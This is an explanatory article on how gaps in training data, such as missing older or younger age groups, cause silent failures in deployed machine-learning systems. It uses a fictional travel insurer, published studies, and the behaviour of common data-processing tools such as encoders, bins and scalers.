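# Gaps in training data and the failures they cause in customer-facing AI systems

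## What a training-data coverage gap is

Engineers train a machine-learning system on past cases, each paired with the right answer, so that it can answer new ones. A coverage gap is a kind of input that users send to the system but that rarely or never appears in its training data. For instance, a speech recogniser trained only on recordings of adults has a gap for children's speech. The system will usually still accept the unfamiliar input and return an answer that looks like any other.

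In this fictional example, a travel insurer runs an assistant on its website that answers questions about cover and produces quotes. The model behind it learned from the insurer's old records, in which every customer was between 18 and 65. A 78-year-old woman asks the assistant for two weeks' cover in Portugal.

Her request may go well, by luck or because her age hardly matters to it. It can also fail in three ways. The program may crash because the code has no category for her age. It may silently alter the input, say by replacing 78 with 65, and price the trip for a younger person. Or the model may receive the correct age and still return a confident wrong answer, such as a premium far below what her claims are likely to cost. For the engineers, a crash is the least bad of these because it leaves an entry in an error log, while the other two leave only a normal-looking quote.

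### How a model learns from examples

The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a learner trying to predict whether a papaya will taste good. Each papaya is described by a short list of features, such as its colour and softness, and labelled 1 if it is tasty or 0 if it is not. The learner works from a finite list of these labelled papayas, which is the training data. If the list contains no green papayas, the learner has no direct evidence about them.

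A fitting procedure searches a large family of possible rules for the one that makes the smallest average error on the list. With n examples, a rule f, and a loss L that puts a number on how wrong each prediction is, the quantity to minimise is:

average training error = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x stands for the input and y for the right answer. The insurer, though, cares about the average error over all future customer requests, which it cannot compute because it does not have those requests yet. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey by Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), sets out the assumption that connects this error to the training error, which is that the training examples and the future requests are independent draws from the same distribution. If they are, the average training error approaches the true error as the number of examples grows, and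 a rule that does well on the old records should do about as well in service. Otherwise, a low training error is no longer good evidence that the rule will do well in service. The insurer could add another million records from customers under 65 and learn more about those customers, but it would learn nothing about the woman of 78.

### Support, and what lies outside it

The training distribution is the mix of cases the training examples came from. Its support is, roughly, the set of inputs that have some chance of occurring under it. More precisely, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines a point as belonging to the support if every open region around it, however small, has a probability above zero. If all the insurer's customers are 65 or younger, an age of 78 is outside the support because the region from 77 to 79 has a probability of zero.

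Chen and Xia show that the training distribution does not determine the relation between input and correct answer outside its support. Any values there would be consistent with the training records, and nobody can estimate the true values from those records, which contain no samples from that region. For example, a rule under which claims level off after 65 and a rule under which they double by 78 fit the insurer's records equally well.

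Prediction beyond the range of the training examples is called extrapolation, and *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) calls it ill-posed unless one adds assumptions about how the new region relates to the old. An actuary can still extrapolate to age 78 by using a national mortality table, but the answer then depends on the table. If engineers supply nothing similar, the answer depends on whatever assumption is built into the type of model.

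A coverage gap can undermine even methods that come with a mathematical guarantee. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) tested 12 methods that give each prediction a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Some were conformal methods, which set the width of the range from the errors on held-back examples. These methods guarantee the 95% provided that the held-back and new cases are interchangeable, so that shuffling them together would change nothing. The guarantee held up well on new cases like those in the training data, where the conformal methods captured at least 94.6% of true values on each of seven engineering datasets. On cases with little or no representation in the training data, average capture fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give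 an answer.

One of the seven datasets has a gap in age. The models learned the strength of concrete from specimens up to 28 days old and then had to predict it for older ones. The twelfth method can decline to answer, and it did so for 97% of the older specimens. Of the few it did answer, its ranges contained the true strength for only 67%. The held-back examples also came from specimens up to 28 days old, so they held no information about errors on older ones. The same explanation applies to other data, such as travel insurance customers, but there is no reason to expect the same percentages there.

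### Out-of-distribution inputs and covariate shift

An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would produce rarely or never. Papers use the term differently. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a strict cutoff and counts every input outside the in-distribution set, while Tamang and colleagues apply the term to a whole test dataset whose distribution differs from the training distribution. The "rarely or never" definition suits customer service, where unfamiliarity is a matter of degree and often comes from a combination of details. The insurer may have many customers aged 64 and many on six-month cruises, but no 64-year-old on a six-month cruise.

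Covariate shift is a change in the overall mix of inputs, while the right answer for any given input stays the same. In symbols, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. Shimodaira first studied the problem in 2000, according to *Progression* (2024), a paper on extrapolation. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a standard example, a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. Contrast and brightness change, but the correct label for a cyclist does not. For the insurer, covariate shift would occur if a favourable write-up in a magazine for pensioners brought in many more older customers, while the correct quote for each of them stayed the same.

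If the old records include some older customers, engineers can check whether the relation "stays as it was", and they can correct for the new mix of customers by giving those records more weight. The proper weight for an input is how often it occurs in service divided by how often it occurred in training. If the records include no older customers, the denominator for a woman of 78 is zero. Reweighting then cannot correct for the missing records, and the training data cannot show whether the relation has stayed the same for older customers.

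### Truncated, top-coded and sparse data

The insurer's records are truncated, which means that every case beyond a limit is missing. A truncated file may not even record how many cases are missing. Someone who opens it sees a table of ages from 18 to 65 with nothing visibly wrong, and can notice the gap only if they already know that 78-year-olds take holidays too.

Top-coded data include people above a certain age but record them all as being that age. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes a large national health survey this way to protect participants' privacy. In the file for August 2021 to August 2023, everyone aged 80 or over is recorded as 80. That group includes 525 of the 11,933 participants, and their weighted mean age is 85. A model fitted to this file learns an average for "80" from a group that is mostly older, so a customer who is 80 gets an answer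 suited to someone of about 85. A customer who enters 93 gives the model an age that never appears in the file.

The limit can also change over time. For the US Current Population Survey, the data distributor IPUMS lists top codes of 99 until 1987, 90 from 1988 to January 2002, and 80 from February 2002 to March 2004. Since April 2004, ages 80 to 84 have been recorded as 80 and all higher ages as 85. A 93-year-old would therefore be recorded as 93, 90, 80 or 85 depending on the interview date, and a model trained on the pooled years would treat these as four different ages.

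Sparse data include the older customers, with their true ages, but only a handful of them. Suppose 12 of the insurer's 200,000 records belonged to people over 75. An age of 78 would then lie inside or close to the support, and the model could learn something about it, but what it learned would depend heavily on what happened to those 12 people. The model may also fit those records poorly, because fitting minimises the average error across all records, and 12 in 200,000 barely affect it.

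Lawal and colleagues measured a milder, related problem. In one of their set-ups, the training and service data covered the same range, but the service cases clustered where training examples were sparse. Performance fell modestly on average, but for most methods the worst-served subgroup did 5 to 10 percentage points worse than the average. One method, a group of five neural networks, captured 91% of true values overall and 81% in its worst subgroup.

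### A gap is not drift

The insurer's gap existed at launch, so the woman of 78 would have had the same trouble on the first day. Drift appears later, as the world changes and the training data stops matching it. Tamang and colleagues give the example of models that forecast electricity demand from past usage, time of day and weather. These models begin to fail as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy. If hospital prices in Portugal doubled next year, drift would make the insurer's quotes wrong even for customers of 40, about whom it has excellent data.

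Checks for drift can miss a coverage gap. A common check compares this month's requests or error rates with last month's. If the training data underrepresents people over 65, but they have made up 4% of enquiries every month since launch, the comparison shows no change and the gap can go unnoticed for years.

Some failures involve both drift and a coverage gap. Lawal and colleagues also studied a low-cost air-quality sensor on an Italian city road. They trained models on data from March to November 2004 to correct the sensor's readings, then kept using them through the winter. From December to March, one method's 95% ranges contained the true value only 69% to 74% of the time, and the three other methods they tracked month by month also fell short of 95%. The sensor was ageing, which is drift. But the models had also never had data from a December or a January, which is a coverage gap. That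 gap existed from the start, but its effects could not be seen until December, and tests on earlier months gave no warning of them.

### Why testing misses the problem

Engineers normally test a model on records that they set aside at random before training. This test detects a model that has merely memorised its examples, but it cannot detect a gap in the records, because the records set aside have the same gap.

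Some constructed numbers show the size of the effect. Say that 4% of the insurer's real enquiries come from people over 65, and that the assistant gets 50% of these wrong, against 5% for everyone else. Out of 10,000 enquiries, 400 come from older customers and produce 200 errors. The other 9,600 produce 480. That makes 680 errors, a true error rate of 6.8%:

0.04 × 50% + 0.96 × 5% = 2.0% + 4.8% = 6.8%

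A test set drawn from the old records contains nobody over 65, so it gives an estimate of 5%. A test set ten times as large would give the same estimate with a smaller margin of error.

Even the true error rate, 6.8% instead of 5%, would not raise much alarm, but it hides a group for whom the assistant is wrong half the time and who account for 29% of all its errors. Medical imaging researchers call this hidden stratification. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of patients. They warned that results on a held-out test set can be falsely reassuring when nobody has labelled those subsets. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) similarly warns that larger subsets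 can dominate a score for the whole test set.

*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes reporting results separately by age or sex as current standard practice. This works for sparse data if the test set includes enough older people to produce a meaningful figure. If the data is truncated and includes no customers over 65, there is no figure to report for them, and a results table can easily omit the group.

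Testing more rigorously on the same records doesn't help either. Lawal and colleagues tuned their models on data from the familiar range. The tuned version beat the default settings 59% of the time on new cases from that range, but only 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, on cases that the training data barely covered or did not cover at all.

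## How age ranges go missing from training data

The fictional travel insurer's records stop at age 65 because older travellers happened to buy their cover elsewhere, not because anyone decided to leave them out. Age ranges also go missing when an organisation turns people away, when the law restricts what it may collect or publish, or when someone tidying the file deletes or merges the highest ages. Finding out the cause helps establish whether the missing data can be recovered. A hospital that publishes every age over 89 as "90 or older" may still have the true ages in its own files, but if a lender refused every applicant over 75, nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

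### People who were never in the data

Researchers who need faces or voices often recruit whoever is easiest to reach, which at a university means students. In *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) examined how face datasets represent age. They read the documentation for 92 datasets that another team had drawn from 277 papers on facial recognition, and downloaded the 31 still available on suitable terms in October 2020.

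Only 24 of the 92 datasets documented age. Five explicitly included people over 65. One, the Iranian Face Database, is listed as including people over 85, although the paper's table gives its maximum age as 85. Of the 616 people in that database, about five (0.81%) were 81 or older.

A quarter of the 24 datasets drew on undergraduates, according to their documentation. One consists of 100 students at Korea University, all aged 20 to 30. The way researchers recorded ages also affected whom they included. Most teams recorded ages when they photographed people in person, which is reliable but slow, and their datasets averaged about 315 people. Teams that worked out ages from public birth dates and photo dates built datasets averaging about 169,000 people, but this method works best for celebrities. One such dataset, Cross-Age Celebrity, includes no one older than 62.

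These figures are old, as the newest of the 24 datasets dates from 2017. They also reflect only documented ages, so the other 68 datasets may include many older people whose ages nobody recorded. Park and colleagues did not test whether models trained on these datasets perform worse for older people.

Newer collections also have unrecorded ages. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) pooled 1.1 million public skin images, many of them without an age. Under-18s accounted for 2.8% of the images labelled with an age, and 3.0% after the researchers used models to fill in the missing labels. They concluded that the unlabelled images did not represent a more diverse population. That conclusion depends on the models being able to recognise children's skin, and if they were trained on the labelled images, they had few examples of children to learn from.

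*Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports that FairFace and UTKFace, the two most inclusive of the five face datasets it audited, lacked age brackets such as 0–2 and 70+. But both datasets have labels for those ages, so anyone who wants to rely on the finding should check it against the files first.

The evidence for speech is more consistent. In the Common Voice project, volunteers record sentences online and check one another's recordings. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) reports that 37% of Pashto contributors were in their twenties, 15% in their thirties, 15% in their forties and 7% in their teens. The remaining 26% includes all other ages and anyone who gave no age. *Arab Voices* (2026), a review of Arabic speech datasets, found speakers' ages in only six of them, and most of the speakers in those six were under 40.

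Paying speakers does not guarantee that a dataset covers all ages. The Fair-speech dataset contains 56 hours of smart-speaker commands from 593 paid speakers, and researchers use it to check whether speech recognisers work equally well for different groups. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) points out that it lacks children and old adults. These are the two age groups for which there is a phonetic reason to expect different error rates. A recogniser could therefore pass a fairness test on Fair-speech without being tested on the callers most likely to have trouble.

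Even collections of elderly speech can miss the oldest speakers. *SeniorTalk* (2025), which introduces a dataset of Chinese speech from people aged 75 and over, mentions a Japanese corpus of elderly speech whose speakers have an average age of 67.6. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, describes child and elderly speech as severely underrepresented. This shortage is not new, since the studies the survey cites date from 2003 to 2025.

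There is much less evidence about text, which chat assistants are trained on. *Helping the Helper* (2026), a study of older adults seeking technology support, states that most large training datasets default to younger people. This is plausible, but the study does not measure it, and doing so would be difficult because most text on the web carries no record of its author's age. The study also argues that asking older adults to write text in the quantities required would be impractical and a burden on them.

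### People whom past decisions removed

A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. Its training data therefore consist of the people it accepted, while the model has to judge everyone who applies. The true default rate for any group is:

default rate = (share accepted × default rate among the accepted) + (share refused × default rate among the refused)

The lender never observes the last term. In a constructed example, 1,000 people over 70 apply for a loan. Loan officers accept 100 of them, mostly people who mention large savings, and three of these default. Suppose that 12% of the 900 refused applicants would have defaulted. The rate for the whole group is then 11.1%:

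0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 12% = 0.3% + 10.8% = 11.1%

A model trained on the accepted applicants learns a rate of 3%. The file lacks ordinary applicants over 70, who don't have large savings. This gap is harder to spot than the travel insurer's because a table of ages would still show 100 customers over 70.

Reject inference methods estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, so that a lender can account for them when it builds a model. One method is reweighting. If the lender accepted one in ten applicants with a certain income and age, each accepted applicant counts as ten people. Another method trains a first model on the accepted applicants, uses it to assign a likely outcome to each refused applicant, and then trains a second model on all applicants. Some lenders make the assigned outcomes worse by a fixed amount, on the assumption that loan officers had good reasons for refusing those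 applicants.

Reweighting works if accepted and refused applicants with the same recorded details would have repaid equally often. In the example they would not have, because the officers relied on savings that nobody entered in the file. Weighting each accepted applicant ten times would still give 3%. Assigned outcomes have the same weakness, since they come from a model trained only on accepted applicants. The fixed penalty may happen to correct this, but nothing in the file shows how large it should be.

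To do better, the lender needs evidence about the applicants it refused. It can ask a credit bureau how they repaid loans from other lenders, although this covers only those who found another lender. It can also lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse and absorb the losses. If it has always refused everyone over 75, it has no borrowers of that age to reweight, just as with the insurer's customer of 78.

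Researchers also exclude people deliberately when they set a study's entry criteria. *FLICU* (2022), a project to predict deaths in intensive care, excluded newborn and children's units. It also required at least 48 hours of measurements per patient, and ended up with 19,414 patients. These are ordinary choices for a study of adults, and the paper states them openly. But anyone who later reused the model would be using one trained without data on children, or on patients who died or left within the first two days.

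### Why children's data are scarce

Some businesses check whether a customer is a child using software that estimates age from a photograph of the face. Training this software requires photographs of children with their true ages. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) examined why developers struggle to get them. Adult face datasets now include millions of people, but the developers and experts interviewed for the study said existing children's datasets include tens of children, or at most hundreds.

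Consent accounts for much of the difference. The study's legal advisers considered it the most suitable legal basis for building a shared database of such photographs, and the report calls it the only viable one. Under UK data protection law, consent must be informed and specific to a purpose, so the organisers might have to ask every family again if another developer later wanted to train on the photographs.

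A parent or guardian has to consent for children under 13, and the organisers need a way to verify that the adult is the child's parent or guardian. According to the legal annex, however, England, Wales and Northern Ireland have no single age at which a child can consent. A parent must decide for a child of any age who cannot understand what the photographs are for. Children must also be able to withdraw their data when they reach the age of consent, so a dataset could shrink after a developer has paid for it.

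The photographs also need correct ages. If organisers asked for a passport or birth certificate, they would exclude children who have neither and might make the sample less representative. Passport offices already hold photographs with verified ages, but people supplied them for another purpose, and they lack the varied lighting, angles and expressions that developers need.

All this makes collection expensive. One participant in an industry workshop suggested that a database for testing alone would need at least 15,000 people at about £50 each, or £750,000. A database that also supported training would need about ten times as many people. Another participant thought £50 was sensible, but these are rough estimates from people in the industry. An organisation that certifies age-estimation tools told the researchers that it had considered building a test database but gave up because it would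 have cost over £1 million, which customers' fees would not have covered.

The study reviewed more than 60 publications and interviewed people from 30 organisations or academic posts, including four vendors of age checks. This is good evidence of the obstacles developers face, but weaker evidence of how many photographs exist, because "tens or at most hundreds" is what interviewees reported and nobody counted. The study also describes official US tests on visa photographs of 6- to 17-year-olds and one vendor that trains on its own data, so some government and company files clearly contain children's photographs. The shortage is of photographs that outside developers can lawfully use.

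The researchers also could not establish how much a larger dataset would improve accuracy, and some of the people they interviewed expected only marginal gains. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, has since repeated the finding that limited data are the main barrier, but it cites the same study and adds no independent evidence.

The study concentrated on faces, but a recording of an identifiable child's voice is also personal data, so a company collecting speech would face similar questions about consent. It is less clear how much those questions explain the shortage of children's speech, since speech datasets also lack older adults, who can consent for themselves.

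### Privacy rules that merge the highest ages

There are few very old people, so an exact age can help identify one of them in a medical file. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, lists the details that hospitals must remove before they can treat a record as anonymous. The list includes all ages over 89 and any dates, even the year of birth, that would reveal such an age. A hospital may instead merge these ages into a single category of "90 or older".

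The rule does not always require this, so a team that needs the true ages of patients in their nineties can ask a hospital for them. A hospital can keep exact ages if a qualified expert determines and documents that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. It can also share a "limited data set", which excludes names and street addresses but can include ages and dates. The recipient must sign an agreement and may use the data only for research, public health or health-care operations.

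Most researchers work with whatever the published file contains. The MIMIC databases, a well-known example, hold records from intensive care and other hospital departments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *The patients table*, a documentation page for the third version, MIMIC-III, explains how the curators disguised high ages. If a patient was over 89 at any point in the records, they set the date of birth to exactly 300 years before the first admission. A woman first admitted at 93 therefore appears to be 300. The method also hides some ages below 89, because a man first admitted at 86 who came back at 90 appears to be 300 at his first admission too. The median true age of the affected patients is 91.4.

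The next version, MIMIC-IV, instead gives an age of 91 to anyone over 89 in their reference year, according to MIMIC's *patients table*. *Outcome Prediction in Critically-Ill Patients with Venous Thromboembolism and/or Cancer* notes that a third database, eICU, uses the text ">89". Anyone who plots the ages in MIMIC-III will notice a cluster at 300 and look for an explanation, but an age of 91 looks ordinary, and someone who skipped the documentation could easily mistake it for the patient's real age.

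### What cleaning does to high ages

Researchers cleaning the data have handled a recorded age of 300 in different ways. *FLICU* changed 300 to 90. *Building Computational Models to Predict One-Year Mortality in ICU Patients* (2018) subtracted 211 years, which turns 300 into 89 and makes most of these patients a little too young. *OASIS +*, a model that predicts deaths in hospital, excluded everyone with a recorded age above 90. In MIMIC-III, this removes every patient whose age was disguised, including those who were exactly 90.

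Excluding people whose ages are top-coded, meaning recorded only as above a cutoff, truncates the data at that cutoff. For example, *Age prediction from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning* trained models to estimate a person's age from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. It used only MIMIC-IV patients who were under 90 throughout their records, so the models had no examples of anyone aged 90 or over. The rule also removed some recordings of people in their late eighties, because a patient recorded at 87 and again at 91 was excluded entirely.

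Sometimes the false ages seem to stay in the data. *An improved prognostic model for predicting the mortality of critically ill patients* reports a mean age of 74.80 ± 55.04 years for 51,121 cases from MIMIC-III. If the second figure is a standard deviation, as is usual, it is too large for human ages. The researchers had excluded patients under 14, and even a group of only 14-year-olds and 120-year-olds with that mean would have a standard deviation of about 52. Most likely, the average included patients whose ages were still recorded as 300. If 5% of patients had that age, and the rest averaged 63 with a standard deviation of 17, the mean would be 74.9 and the standard deviation 54, close to the published figures.

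Deleting outliers can also remove people whose ages are correct. A common rule takes the first and third quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the data, and discards any value more than 1.5 times the distance between them below the first or above the third. Suppose the travel insurer did have a few older customers, and its quartiles were 31 and 47. These are 16 years apart, so the upper limit is 47 + 1.5 × 16 = 71. The script would delete a real 78-year-old customer as a probable error, and the insurer's own data cleaning would create a gap above age 71.

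The 2018 mortality study tested this kind of outlier rule on laboratory results, but not on ages. Its predictions were better with the outliers left in, and the paper suggests this may be because the outliers included abnormal results. Extreme values in a medical file often belong to the sickest patients, whose data matters most for training a mortality model.

Some extreme ages are mistakes. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) treats the age of 238 recorded for one chest X-ray in a Vietnamese dataset as missing. It puts five other X-rays, with recorded ages from 118 to 124, in the oldest age band. Almost nobody has ever lived that long, so most or all of these ages are probably wrong too. Five X-rays make little difference to a large dataset, but they could distort the results for the oldest band if it contains few other X-rays.

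### Brackets that hide who is inside them

A dataset that labels people only as "50 and over" still includes them but doesn't record the age differences between them. Park and colleagues found that face datasets often used broad brackets like this. The oldest category in one was "31 and above". Another divided adults into 20–30, 30–45, 45–60 and over 60, and a third used 18–44, 45–59 and 60–74. A team that pooled the last two datasets could not line up the categories. The Large Age-Gap dataset, which pairs early and late photographs of celebrities, labels them only "young" or "old".

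Constructed figures for the travel insurer show how much a wide bracket can conceal. Say that 2,000 customers ticked "50 and over", of whom 1,900 were in their fifties, 90 in their sixties and 10 over 70. Their average claims cost £40, £70 and £150 respectively. The average for the whole bracket is £41.90:

(1,900 × £40 + 90 × £70 + 10 × £150) / 2,000 = £41.90

If age bracket is the model's only input, it will predict a cost of about £42 for a 78-year-old customer, when people like her cost £150. The insurer could truthfully report that it had data on 2,000 customers aged 50 and over. If it also kept dates of birth, it could split the bracket later, but it would find only ten customers over 70.

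The Fair-speech dataset leaves out children and old adults, and its narrow age brackets don't make up for their absence. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* criticises the dataset for dividing age too finely, because there is little to gain from separating one group of middle-aged adults from another.

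## What data-processing code does with an age it has not seen

Before a customer's age reaches the model, ordinary code reads it from a form on the insurer's website, checks it, and sorts it into a band or rescales it, because most models accept only numbers in a fixed layout. Crashes mostly happen in these steps. Once a valid number gets through, the model nearly always returns an answer.

Many steps have limits from the training data, such as a lowest and highest age. How a step handles a 78-year-old depends on its type and often on a single setting.

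### Category encoders

Suppose the insurer's code sorts ages into five bands, from 18–25 up to 56–65. A model cannot do arithmetic on the text "36–45", so an encoder gives each band its own column and puts a 1 in the column for the customer's band and a 0 in the others. A 40-year-old becomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The encoder takes its list of columns from the training data, so it has no column for the band 76–85.

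By default, scikit-learn's *OneHotEncoder*, a tool in a free Python machine-learning library, stops with an error when it receives an unknown category. If an engineer changes the setting from "error" to "ignore", the encoder represents the 78-year-old's age as 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. A pricing model that adds an amount for each age band then adds nothing for that person's age.

The "ignore" setting can also give her a false age. Engineers often drop one column as redundant, since a customer who is in none of the other four bands must be in the fifth. If they drop the column for 18–25, a row of four zeros means "aged 18 to 25". An unknown band also produces four zeros, and scikit-learn's *Preprocessing data* guide confirms that the two cases are encoded identically. The insurer would then price a 78-year-old's trip as if she were 25 or younger.

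Another setting puts unknown categories into a column for infrequent ones, if the encoder has such a column. The guide suggests this when the training data may lack some categories. This is reasonable for web browsers, because rare browsers are much alike. But ages have an order, and the infrequent band might be the youngest. If 18–25 was the only band with few customers, the encoder would again group the 78-year-old with them.

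Engineers can instead list the bands by hand and include 76–85. The encoder would then accept her age, but the new column would contain only zeros in the training data, so the model would learn nothing about what a 1 there means.

By default, scikit-learn's encoder stops with an error at an unknown category, while category_encoders encodes it like any other value. A team that switched libraries without checking this setting could stop seeing errors and assume the problem had gone away.

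### Bins

The step that sorts ages into bands also has limits. In pandas, a Python library for working with tables, the function `cut` takes a list of band edges. If the edges are 17, 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65, an age of 78 is beyond the last edge, and `cut` returns a missing-value marker without raising an error.

A small mistake in setting the edges can exclude customers who are well represented in the training data. By default, each band includes its upper edge but not its lower one, so if an engineer types 18 as the first edge instead of 17, every 18-year-old becomes a missing value too.

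scikit-learn's *KBinsDiscretizer* handles the same age differently. It works out the edges from the training data, but when it sorts new customers it replaces the lowest edge with minus infinity and the highest with infinity. The 78-year-old therefore lands in the top band with customers in their early sixties. So would someone who typed 780 by mistake.

Engineers can get the same result from `cut` by making infinity the last edge. The scikit-learn guide does this in an example that labels everyone over 60 a "senior citizen", including a person of 97. The insurer's "over 60" band would look complete, although all its training examples would be of people aged 61 to 65.

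A different problem arises if an engineer gives `cut` a number of bands instead of a list of edges. The function then divides the range of ages it receives into bands of equal width. For training data from 18 to 65, five bands have inner edges at about 27, 37, 46 and 56. For a day's enquiries from customers aged 18 to 88, the inner edges are 32, 46, 60 and 74. A 50-year-old would move from the fourth band to the third because the oldest customer that day was 88 rather than 65.

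### Scalers

Some models work better when all their inputs have a similar size, so engineers rescale ages to run from 0 to 1. scikit-learn's *MinMaxScaler* does this with the lowest and highest values in the training data. For the insurer, the formula is:

scaled age = (age − 18) / (65 − 18)

A min-max scaler fitted to ages 18 to 65 converts 18 to 0, 65 to 1, and 78 to 60/47, or about 1.28. By default, the scaler passes 1.28 to the model, which then has the customer's correct age but has to extrapolate. If an engineer turns on clipping, the scaler reduces every result above 1 to 1, so the model receives the same value for a customer of 78 as for a customer of 65.

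According to the scaler's documentation, clipping helps to avoid unintended behaviour in models that are sensitive to out-of-range inputs, such as linear models. The documentation also warns that clipping does not prevent a shift between training and later data, and that it can distort the later data. Clipping also loses information, so if the insurer logged only the scaled ages, nobody could later work out how many of the customers recorded as 1 were 65 and how many were 90.

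Clipping would do little harm if claims levelled off after 65, but the insurer's records cannot settle that.

### Lookup tables

Insurers often keep prices in a table that lists a multiplier for the basic premium for each age band. If no row covers age 78, the result depends on how the programmer wrote the lookup. Looking up a missing key in a Python dictionary with square brackets raises an error. The dictionary's `get` method instead returns `None`, or a default if the programmer supplied one. When pandas matches ages against a table of intervals, it returns a missing value for any age that no interval covers.

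A default can do more damage than an empty value. If the programmer set the default multiplier to 1 to keep the website running, the 78-year-old gets the standard price.

Some encoders work like a lookup table with a default built in. The scikit-learn guide describes one, called `TargetEncoder`, which replaces each category with a blend of two averages from the training data:

code for a band = λ × (average for the band) + (1 − λ) × (average for everyone)

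Here λ = n / (m + n), where n is the number of training examples in the band and m is a smoothing setting. The fewer examples a band has, the closer its code is to the average for everyone. With no examples, λ is zero and the code is that average.

In constructed figures, suppose that claims average £40 across all the insurer's customers, £60 for those aged 56 to 65, and £150 for those over 75. With no training examples over 75, the encoder would give the 78-year-old a code of £40, which is lower than the code for a customer of 60. If the file included 12 customers over 75, and m was 20, her code would be £81.25:

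12/32 × £150 + 20/32 × £40 = £56.25 + £25 = £81.25

That is closer, but still little more than half of what customers like her cost. The smoothing keeps the insurer from relying too much on 12 people by treating them as more like everyone else.

### Stop, missing value, clamp or wrong value

Apart from the scaler without clipping, which passes on the correct age, these steps do one of four things with a 78-year-old.

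| Result | Steps that produce it | What the next step receives |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Encoder set to reject unknown categories; dictionary lookup without a default | Nothing |
| Missing value | Encoder set to ignore unknown categories, with all columns kept; pandas bins that end at 65; interval table with no matching row | A row of zeros or a missing-value marker |
| Clamp to the nearest known value | Scaler with clipping; bins with outer edges at infinity | 65, or the top age band |
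| Wrong value | Encoder set to ignore unknown categories, with the youngest band dropped; lookup with an unsuitable default | "Aged 18 to 25", or an average customer |

A missing value often leads to one of the other results later in processing. The scaler leaves the blank unchanged, and some models then stop with an error because they cannot accept it. In other systems, an earlier step fills blanks with the average age in the training data, which might be 41. The insurer's code would then have treated a 78-year-old as a 41-year-old after two steps that each look sensible by themselves.

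### Why a crash can do less harm

Fast Forward Labs' *Two approaches for data validation in ML production* (2019) makes a similar comparison for bad data in general. The newsletter describes crashes as painful and immediate, but a slow decline in a model's performance as perhaps worse, because it is hard to debug and isolate. This is a practitioner's judgement, offered without measurements. *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, by Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google (2019), lists the ability of machine-learning systems to "soldier on" through unexpected data among the main challenges they faced when building a tool to catch errors.

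Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 enquiries a month, 400 of them from people over 65. If the encoder stops with an error on each of those 400, the log will show about 13 errors a day, all from the same line of code. An engineer could find the cause the same day, and in the meantime the customers could phone for a quote.

If the code clamps their ages instead, the log stays empty. Suppose 100 of the 400 buy policies priced for average claims of £60, but their claims will average £150. The insurer loses £90 on each policy, or £9,000 a month. It sees no sign of the problem until the claims come in, perhaps months later and mixed in with everyone else's.

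The crash is the better result only if somebody reads the log and the customers have another way to get help. It can also affect customers of ordinary ages. If the insurer prices 10,000 renewals overnight in one batch, a single unknown age can make the encoder reject the whole batch. An engineer in a hurry to fix this may change "error" to "ignore", which stops the crashes but encodes each older customer's age as a row of zeros.

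### The passenger of 101 recorded as a baby

A wrong value that raises no error can still affect a customer. The BBC's *Airline keeps mistaking 101-year-old woman for baby* reports that in 2024 American Airlines' systems treated a passenger named Patricia, born in 1922, as if she had been born in 2022, although her daughter had booked her an adult ticket online. A BBC reporter on the same flight witnessed the mix-up.

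Patricia and the cabin crew laughed about it that time. But the same thing had happened the year before, and on one earlier trip the airport staff had expected a baby and had not arranged a wheelchair, so she and her daughter had to wait on the plane after the other passengers had left. Her daughter also had to carry their luggage almost a mile between gates.

Two news reports attribute this to a fault in how a booking or airport system handled dates, and neither mentions a learned model. According to the BBC, the system apparently could not process such an early birth date and used one 100 years later. The airline had not replied to the BBC's request for comment. The Independent's *American Airlines repeatedly mistakes 101-year-old woman for a baby* describes the same fault but relies on the BBC's account. Software that stores only the last two digits of a year can make this mistake, since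 "22" could mean 1922 or 2022, but nobody has confirmed this as the cause.

The case shows how ordinary code can turn an unusual age into a believable one. It is therefore not evidence that gaps in training data harm airline passengers. A check for impossible ages would have accepted the record, because airlines carry many one-year-olds, but a check that compared the age with the adult ticket could have caught the error. A crash during booking might have led someone to correct the date before Patricia needed a wheelchair.

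### Schema validation

A schema is a written list of what each field in the data may contain. The insurer's schema might require age to be a whole number from 18 to 120 and never blank. Validation software checks the data against the schema and reports any violations. Zinkevich and colleagues described such a system at Google in 2019, when hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of data a day. They reported that it caught errors earlier, improved models and saved engineers' time, although they were assessing a system they had developed themselves.

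Google's free version, TensorFlow Data Validation, can check training data and data in service against the same schema, with exceptions where the two should differ, according to TensorFlow's guide. For example, past records need to include the cost of claims, which isn't yet known for a new enquiry. An upper age limit of 120 would catch the ages of 300 in the MIMIC-III hospital records during training, and in service it would catch a redesigned web form that sent the year of birth instead of the age.

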